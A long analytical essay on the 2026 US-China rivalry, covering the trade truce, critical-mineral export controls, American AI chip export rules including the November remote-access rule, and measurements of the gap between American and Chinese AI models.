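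A larger dispute over tariffs is still to come. American courts have struck down the tariffs that Trump imposed under an emergency-powers law, and the administration intends to replace them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices after an investigation. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expects to finish one such investigation, into excess factory capacity in China and elsewhere, by the end of 2026, just before the truce runs out. The Straits Times reported that, according to people familiar with the plan, the new tariffs would not push total rates above those in existing deals. If so, they would restore what Washington lost in court. Beijing has not committed to treating them as a replacement, and said in November that it would adjust its own tariffs "in light of developments".

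However, on 24 November 2026 China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These metals are used in chips and military equipment, and China makes 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to the Biden administration's chip controls, and the suspension agreed after Busan was due to end on 27 November. According to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the extension runs until 27 January 2027, which is 17 days after the rest of the truce ends.

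The pause has a large exception. The 2024 notice had two clauses, and China suspended only the one that covers American buyers in general. The other, which bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes, remained in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Some banned shipments probably get through, because customs officers can't easily tell whether gallium will be used in a phone charger or a radar. Even so, China never agreed to supply the US military during the truce.

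The United States and China have suspended old restrictions but also added new ones, so the rivalry is not postponed if postponement requires both sides to stop adding restrictions. Both have still shown restraint. The new measures before November were all far less harmful than a rare earth cut-off or a 145% tariff would be, and both governments seem to have chosen them with that in mind.

### Hass's three scenarios

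Before the midterms, Hass set out three paths for the rest of Trump's presidency. In a "soft landing", the leaders seek a lasting improvement in relations. They meet regularly, build structured dialogues and adopt a common vocabulary. The United States relaxes its chip controls, China lifts its restrictions on minerals, and most Chinese military activity in the Taiwan Strait moves back to China's side of the median line. In a "hard split", Trump decides that Xi has given him nothing and turns on China, as he did in 2020. He widens sanctions, pushes supply chains out of China and threatens allies that buy Chinese AI. Under "buy time and build insulation", neither leader expects lasting improvement, and both use the calm to make their countries less dependent on each other.

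Hass judged buying time the most likely outcome, mainly because both governments were already doing it and it served their larger plans. He also saw obstacles to the alternatives. A soft landing would probably need a major bargain, perhaps a fourth communiqué on Taiwan, and Xi has reason not to concede much for one. Chinese leaders doubt that Trump controls his own officials, see him change his mind often, and know the next president may drop whatever he signs. Trump had little to gain from a hard split. Hass knew of no data showing that toughness on China helps Republican candidates, and Trump had spent months telling voters about his friendship with Xi.

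The US and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026, set up boards and agreed on a phrase. These steps made much of the year look like a soft landing, but they were easy to take. Washington widened its chip controls instead of relaxing them, and Beijing kept its licensing requirements for minerals.

The year was also more tense than in Hass's preferred scenario. He expected the two leaders to tell their officials not to inflame relations, but officials in Washington took several steps that did. Singleton's description is closer to what happened: the governments test each other's weak points, apply pressure and return to talks between the leaders before the relationship breaks down. He adds that China can wait and keep the leverage it has, while the United States must use the time to build mines and factories, which is slow, expensive and brings little electoral benefit.

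### Mutual vulnerability or trouble at home

Hass thinks the calm exists because each country can badly hurt the other. Noah Smith attributed it to tired voters and distracted leaders in the United States and to economic trouble in China. Governments can have both motives at once, but the explanations lead to different expectations about when the countries step back, where they hold back and what would end the calm.

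The timing supports Hass's explanation. Twice in 2025, Washington escalated, China restricted rare earths, and Washington retreated, first in Geneva in May and then in Busan in October. American voters were hardly more exhausted at the end of October than when the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule a month earlier, and China's property slump was already four years old, but the threat to American supplies was new in those weeks.

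The pattern of restraint also suggests fear of retaliation rather than exhaustion. The two governments held back where retaliation would hurt them most and carried on elsewhere, whereas exhausted governments would presumably have held back on most fronts. In June, for instance, Beijing spared Nvidia and the other big American chipmakers, whose products Chinese companies want. Domestic politics better explains other parts of the deal, such as the soybeans for farm states and the promises on fentanyl. It explains what Trump wanted in return for stopping better than it explains why he stopped.

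The events of November 2026 fit poorly with Hass's argument. Fear of retaliation did not stop Washington from issuing its chip rule while it still depended on Chinese minerals, and within two weeks of the date when the gallium ban could return. Officials may have guessed that Xi wanted quiet before the 2027 Party Congress, which would support the domestic explanation, or that China was vulnerable too. Shortly after the mineral decision, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing 737s, Boeing's biggest order from a Chinese airline since 2017. China's restraint that week is consistent with either explanation.

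The clearest evidence would come from one cause changing while the other stayed the same. The Congress that sits from January 2027 will be an early test, because it has a new majority and American mineral supplies will hardly have changed.

### How far insulation has got

China still controls more than 70% of the world's rare earth production and nearly 90% of its refining capacity, according to Kok. The largest source outside China is MP Materials' mine at Mountain Pass in California, which produces a little over 10% of world output and is the only active rare earth mine in the United States.

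A country can mine its own ore and still depend on another country. Before the Pentagon invested in MP Materials, the company had one customer, the state-linked Chinese company Shenghe Resources, which was also a large shareholder. In July 2025 the Pentagon overtook Shenghe as the biggest owner. The US government kept investing after the Busan truce, and in January 2026 it acquired 10% of USA Rare Earth as part of a $1.6 billion investment. USA Rare Earth planned to start making magnets in Oklahoma later in 2026 and to open a mine in Texas in 2028. Governments make such investments when they expect to need protection from a rival.

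China put export controls on the two companies five weeks after the White House announced that China would address American complaints about restrictions on rare earth processing equipment. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told Kok that the sanctioned firms relied little on China, so the controls may do limited damage. But they show that China is willing to directly obstruct American efforts to reduce dependence on China, while racing to end its own dependence on the United States.

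Hass's measures of China's progress include advanced chips, AI, and aircraft engines and parts. The Boeing orders suggest that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the engines and parts. Its own airliner, the C919, uses engines from an American-French joint venture.

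## American controls on AI chips

Chinese AI companies still want foreign chips. Since 2025 the Trump administration has restricted sales of one Nvidia chip to China and then allowed them again, offered China a much faster chip, and limited Chinese companies' use of similar chips in other countries. It has kept Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market throughout.

American rules rank AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is how many trillion calculations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Memory speed matters too, because a chip running a model to answer users' questions spends much of its time fetching parts of the model from memory.

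| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | American policy on sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Licences available since August 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case decisions since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 | Case-by-case decisions since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Licence normally refused |

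### The H20 and China's refusal to buy

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within limits that the Biden administration tightened in October 2023. The chip has only about 15% of the H200's processing performance, but its memory is nearly as fast, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticized American officials for taking months to act on warnings while chips of this type kept reaching China.

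In April 2025, during the tariff war, the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the administration promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

The trade talks had changed in those three months, though the H20 was still the same chip. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the resumption of sales to China's supply of rare earth magnets. *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, an Asia Society analysis by Kelly and Hirson, reports that Washington had already warned companies around the world in May that using Huawei's AI chips would violate American export controls, and that Beijing responded by tightening its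 rare earth licences.

Beijing then discouraged its own companies from buying the H20. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. Its H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement was introduced to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

Chinese officials may really have feared sabotage, or they may have wanted to reserve the market for Huawei. They may also have been holding out for a better chip, which Washington offered a few months later.

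### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is more than six times that of the H20. Kelly and Hirson had thought a major agreement on AI chips unlikely, because Trump seemed to have accepted that the United States should not give up its lead in computing power.

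The rule implementing the decision took effect on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had normally refused licences for such chips, but would now decide case by case if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not.

The rule's conditions protect American buyers first. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. It can send China at most half as many of the chips as it ships to American customers, so if Americans had received a million H200s, China could have 500,000. Those would have the processing performance of about 3.3 million H20s.

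Other conditions deal with security. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips in the United States before they go to China. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use its chips remotely, and the exporter must give the US government a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The testing requirement also helped the administration collect its 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government charges an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing.

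China again hesitated to let in Nvidia's H200 chips. In January Chinese customs officers reportedly turned H200s away, but later that month Beijing reportedly approved several hundred thousand for a few large technology companies. At the end of February Nvidia told investors that it had licences for small quantities but no revenue from them, and that it did not know whether China would allow the chips in.

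The January rule treated Chinese companies less favourably abroad than at home. A Chinese company had a fair chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai, but could expect a refusal if it wanted them for its own data centre in Malaysia. It could still rent H200s in Malaysia from someone else without a licence.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

That gap was much older than the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Officials controlled where chips went and who owned them, but not who used them. Renting chips became "a path of least resistance" for companies that couldn't buy them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's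 *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

The House of Representatives tried to close the gap in 2024 by passing a bill on remote access, but it stalled in the Senate. The House later passed a revised version, which industry groups and foreign governments resisted because it would give the US government broad new powers over cloud computing (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The administration acted first, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its main provision now requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country if the supplier knows that the site will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo,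 such as Russia or Iran. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, which would fit into fewer than a hundred standard servers. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count as one if their operators link them to share work and data. The rule also covers a change of use, so an operator that bought chips for European customers can't later rent them to a Chinese company above the limit without a licence. The control still applies if the chips are put inside foreign-made servers.

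Exporters now also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries the bureau considers unusually likely to pass them on to buyers the United States wants to exclude. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. The bureau threatens penalties, such as import restrictions, against governments that tolerate evasion.

Three exceptions make the rule narrower:

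- American companies can receive chips in the five countries without the new country licence, provided that someone files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.
- The limit on renting to Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shopper or social media user sees. The same chips could train a chatbot, so a data centre has to know what its customer is doing with them.
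- Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026). Those chips never leave the country, and American officials can cut off access more easily than they could in Malaysia.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to order advanced chips from foreign factories. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and these designers now have fewer ways to prove otherwise.

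Finally, the rule rescinds the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published five days before leaving office. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that treated groups of countries differently, and controlled exports of the weights (internal numbers) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Diffusion Rule, but took 18 months to do so. In that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters reporting in The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The November rule is tougher on Chinese customers than the rules previously in force, but easier on most other countries than Biden's plan would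 have been.

A scandal probably hastened the rule, though the Commerce Department was already working on one, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bessent, whose department helped to write the rule, accused Commerce of restricting sales to Megaspeed too late.

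### A Chinese lab renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose an AI lab in Hangzhou wants to train a model on 2,000 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using a similar number of chips, 2,048, to train its V3 model in 2024.

Before November, a Malaysian company could buy the chips without an American licence, because it was not Chinese and Malaysia was not on the list. The lab would sign a rental contract, send its data to Malaysia over the internet, train the model there and download it. Under the 2009 advice, the rental was not an export.

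Together, 2,000 H200s have about 31.6 million TPP, more than two and a half times the new rule's limit. If the Malaysian company hasn't bought the chips yet, the exporter needs a licence to send them to Malaysia and must also comply with the separate restriction on the lab's use. If the company was already renting them to the lab when the rule came out, it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". American officials can't easily take back chips already in Malaysia, but they can stop the company from buying the next generation.

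Signing the contract through a subsidiary in Singapore wouldn't help the lab, because its parent would still be in Hangzhou. The lab's main options are these:

| How the lab gets its chips | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys H200s for a data centre in China | Licence, decided case by case | No change |
| Buys H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia | Licence, normally refused | No change |
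| Rents 2,000 H200s from a Malaysian company | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| Rents 2,000 H200s in Malaysia from an American company | No licence | Licence, decided case by case |
| Rents 500 H200s from a Malaysian company | No licence | No licence for this use if the site stays under the limit, but new chips need a country licence |
| Rents chips in the United States | No licence | No licence |

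The lab might also try to spread its work over several small data centres. Training is difficult to split up this way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and the links between the sites would make them count as one data centre. Answering users' questions is much easier to split up, since each site can run its own copy of the finished model. The rule will therefore probably restrict the training of large models more than their use.

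### How much compute China rents and smuggles

Before the new rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. Another 7% would come from smuggling, according to The Straits Times. If the forecast was right, the United States is now trying to close channels that would have supplied almost two-fifths of that compute.

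Press reports give these shares without the calculation behind them. Any such forecast has to convert the chips that China makes, buys legally, smuggles and rents into a common unit and add them up. The choice of unit can change the result greatly. The institute, known as IFP, estimated that without exports or smuggling, chips made in 2026 would give the United States between 21 and 49 times as much new AI compute as China, depending on whether analysts measure Nvidia's Blackwell chips on 8-bit or 4-bit calculations.

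*Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews, cites the South China Morning Post for a forecast that China will have remote access to the equivalent of one million Nvidia H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The H100 is an older chip with about the same processing performance as the H200. If those 2.8 million are the same rented chips as in IFP's forecast, China would have the equivalent of almost nine million H100s in total, about 600,000 of them smuggled.

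The rental figure is probably more reliable than the smuggling one, because large data centres need land, power and lenders and so leave public records, which smugglers try to avoid. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A range that wide makes a precise share like 7% doubtful.

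Megaspeed shows why the two channels are hard to separate. It rented computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which American rules then allowed, but officials also suspect it of illegally sending chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to an official statement reported by ABC News. Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. The new country licences should give American officials better records of such shipments, unless smugglers move to a country where exporters still don't need a licence.

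### The case for selling

Nvidia earned about $17 billion from China in the financial year that ended in January 2025, and companies can spend such income on designing better chips. American chip companies make about three-quarters of their sales abroad, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. The paper argues for exporting American AI in general, however, not for arming a rival with it.

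The revenue argument is weaker when chips are scarce. If other customers would buy every chip Nvidia can get made, sales to China mostly change who receives the chips. The administration evidently worried about this, because it required H200 exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones.

Supporters of sales also want to keep China dependent on American technology. Lutnick argued in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough that its developers get "addicted" to American products. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips have to redo much of that work before they can switch to Huawei's. Every Nvidia sale may also deprive Huawei of money and experience that would help it catch up.

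Ryan Hass thinks mutual vulnerability explains the truce. If he is right, the United States benefits from having something China needs. Cutting China off also gives it more reason to find a substitute.

But China's behaviour counts heavily against the dependence argument. Beijing steered companies away from the H20 and was slow to let in the H200, even though Chinese AI labs wanted better chips. IFP expects China to keep up demand for domestic chips by requiring some buyers to use them, whatever Washington decides. Beijing can therefore refuse the dependence that American sales are meant to create. Chinese companies that rent or smuggle Nvidia chips still depend on them, so Washington has that leverage without approving chip sales to China.

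### The case for denial and China's own chips

Opponents of selling chips to China claim that compute is its bottleneck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the American lead in AI rests on computing power alone, because China can match the United States in data, talent and ideas. On this view, selling chips gives away the only important American advantage.

China makes so little advanced compute that imports could quickly change the balance. IFP estimated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 if China received no American chips, but less than four times as much if Washington approved the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China. The lower estimate assumes that China would buy very large numbers of B30As, which is less certain given its treatment of the H20.

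David Feith, a former official on Trump's National Security Council, wrote in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times in 2027. He said Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which had been on sale for three months, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He also said Huawei was likely to produce only 1 to 2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States. Feith took this production estimate from IFP, so he does not independently confirm it.

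Huawei's chips are weaker partly because its main manufacturer, SMIC, lacks ASML's most advanced machines, which the Dutch government has not let ASML sell to China. Since December 2024, American controls have also restricted China's access to the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei partly makes up for this by joining hundreds of its weaker chips into one system. This takes far more electricity, which China can supply, but also more chips, which are scarce.

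The Council on Foreign Relations sees Huawei's troubles as evidence that the controls are working. The controls probably explain much of the gap, but a shortage of money explains some of it too. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the House China committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs were short of both chips and capital. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. So even without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought less compute than their American rivals. The controls may also have discouraged some spending, since a company has less use for money if it can't buy the chips it wants.

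Chinese labs have produced good models despite American chip controls, though Chan placed those models several months or more behind the American frontier. RAND's explanation is that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A lab can gather enough chips for one important model, but a shortage makes it harder to run many experiments or serve millions of users.

The case for denying China advanced chips is harder to judge over several years. Kelly and Hirson report that Chinese leaders are increasingly confident of breaking the American hold on these chips, and the controls give them a good reason to keep funding the effort. But selling chips to China could also weaken the controls on chipmaking equipment, because allies such as the Netherlands and Japan have less reason to withhold equipment if the United States is selling China finished chips.

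The evidence so far favors denying China AI chips over selling them for the next few years. Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia, so American sales would mostly add to China's compute. Sales are also unlikely to keep China dependent on American chips for long, because Beijing restricts buyers.

### Pause, bargaining chip or denial

Washington used the H20 as a bargaining chip, by Bessent's own account. The H200 is harder to describe that way, because Trump's clearest gain was a share of the proceeds and he announced no major Chinese concession in return. He may have meant it as a gesture of goodwill, but Beijing was slow to accept it.

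Washington also partly paused new restrictions. According to Stan, Bloomberg described an unwritten bargain in which Washington held off on new technology controls and China kept supplying critical minerals. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule fits that description, as does Trump's suggestion that Lutnick delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel. The bargain weakened in November, although China continued to supply the minerals.

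The US never paused its controls on the best chips. Even the January rule, which eased sales of the H200, cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". A government with that aim is still competing. The aim resembles the one Jake Sullivan stated in 2022, except that Trump's officials are willing to allow sales of chips from further behind the frontier. Noah Smith's description of a mutual pause therefore fits American chip policy poorly.

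It is less clear how firmly Washington will enforce the newest controls. In early December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) described a choice between making deals with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and called a middle course more likely. The November rule allows any of these, because officials can approve or refuse each licence. The trade truce expires about five weeks before existing data centres must have their licences. If Washington approves most of the licences after a new trade deal, the rule will also have served as leverage in the trade talks. If it refuses them while the truce continues, the truce will not have eased the competition over compute.

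## The contest between American and Chinese AI models

American chip controls limit the hardware Chinese AI labs can use, but neither the controls nor friendlier diplomacy stopped the labs from releasing better models. In the six weeks after the Busan truce of October 2025, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek released new flagship models in China, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did the same in the United States.

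Progress at the frontier did not slow either. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group reports that the world's best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

The build-up continued through the tariff war and the truce, although the companies' commercial motives could explain that even if the governments were not rivals.

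### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.3

In January 2025 DeepSeek, then little known outside China, released a reasoning model called R1. The release cut the value of American technology stocks by $1 trillion, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. R1 scored 139 on Epoch's index, between the scores of two OpenAI models released one and four months earlier. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model, change it and run it on their own computers. Most leading Chinese labs now release such "open-weight" models, while the top American labs keep their weights secret and sell access.

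China did not overtake the United States in 2025. By December, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates AI models for the government. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind leading American models. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

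Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, seemed to close most of the remaining gap with American models. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up".

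Even on the 35 tests whose results Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A week after Kimi K3's release, British and American government evaluators tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

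Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on an index of economically useful tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 a task, compared with $2.34.

American models widened their lead again in the autumn. By 8 December, they held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January. Z.ai had also lost its price advantage, since its newer GLM-5.4 cost five times as much per task as an OpenAI model that scored 15 points higher.

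### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 attracted attention mainly because it appeared to match Mythos, the Anthropic model on which Niall Ferguson based his warning about a first strike. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a version that Anthropic restricted access to. Noah Smith discussed the results in a 2026 Noahpinion essay.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym: find software flaws and confirm they are real | 84.5% | 83.8% |
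| ExploitBench: turn known flaws into attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 percentage points on CyberGym means very little. The test has about 1,500 tasks, so the lead is about ten tasks and could easily be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, which suggests the best models were clustering near the limit of what the test could measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the same problem in earlier comparisons of Mythos with GPT-5.5. The large difference between those two models became clear only on harder tests, including ExploitBench.

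ExploitBench tests a model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets credit for each stage of an attack. It might first crash the program, then read and change memory that should be off limits, and finally run code of its choosing. A crash shows a defender that something needs fixing, but an attacker usually has to reach the last stage to take over a machine.

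Mythos 5 also gained more from extra time. When Z.ai allowed six hours instead of two, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more tasks and Mythos 5 completed 66 more. The Chinese model was therefore about as good at finding flaws, which is useful to defenders, but clearly worse at the difficult later stages of an attack.

Still, Chinese labs were improving quickly at that later work. In the government evaluators' tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, though Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target. Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai used the same base model for both but gave GLM-5.3 longer and more varied training.

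Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could build complete attacks without human help. The tests came about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model able to build such attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for many years, put the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months in the spring of 2026. He wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, published by the Asia Society, that it had once been 12 to 14 months. *Red Lines*, a 2026 study by the Center for a New American Security, put it at three to 12 months. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could grow to nine months.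 Britain's AI Security Institute measured only the cyber skills of open-weight models. It found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | Leading models | 2–3 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 on average |
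| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 4–7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, overall | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | 8 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro looked only two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek selected. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, so developers could not train their models on those questions.

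| CAISI's test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

A reader who saw only the first two rows would think the models were nearly equal.

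CAISI combines such results using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then finds the scores that best fit the results. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

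Gaps given as percentages are harder to interpret, because two models can get similar scores despite a big difference in ability if most of the questions are easy for both. In April, Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October.

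Measuring the gap in months can also mislead, because when the leader speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still lose ground in ability. Epoch found that the best open-weight models in early 2026 were four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. At the frontier's average pace, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Both figures can be right because American models were improving faster than usual at the time.

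The Artificial Analysis index also changed during 2026 and now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complicated, multi-step tasks. That explains some of the growth in the American lead from four points to 18, and the rest came from new American models. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one, which widened the lead from 12 points to 18.

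All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Smith points out that Anthropic finished training the original Mythos in January 2026 and began using it internally in February, but didn't release a preview until April. GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after that preview but seven months after Mythos finished training. Anthropic has also said that it has better unreleased models. Z.ai must have finished training GLM-5.3 before August too, though Smith thinks a company trying to catch up has less reason to delay a release. The gap between the two countries' best models is therefore probably larger than the public one, though nobody outside the labs can measure by how much.

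The better measurements for the first half of 2026 suggest that Chinese models lagged American ones by about four to eight months. Chinese labs narrowed the gap in the summer, at least on some tasks, but had fallen back by December.

### Investment and computing power

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global. The United States produced 50 notable models that year and China 30. Private investment understates China's total effort because it leaves out state funds and subsidised computing centres. But the budgets of Alibaba and Microsoft suggest that Chinese companies also spend much less than American ones.

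American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) by Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden. The gap between individual labs can be larger, and Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek.

China can stay within a few months of the United States with a seventh of the compute partly because some American labs have used their compute inefficiently. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, while Elon Musk's xAI used almost 90 times as many for Grok 3 and got a slightly lower score. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and the tested version of Grok 3 did not.

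Following is also cheaper than leading. A lab that knows a method works can skip the experiments that failed. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but badly at building attacks.

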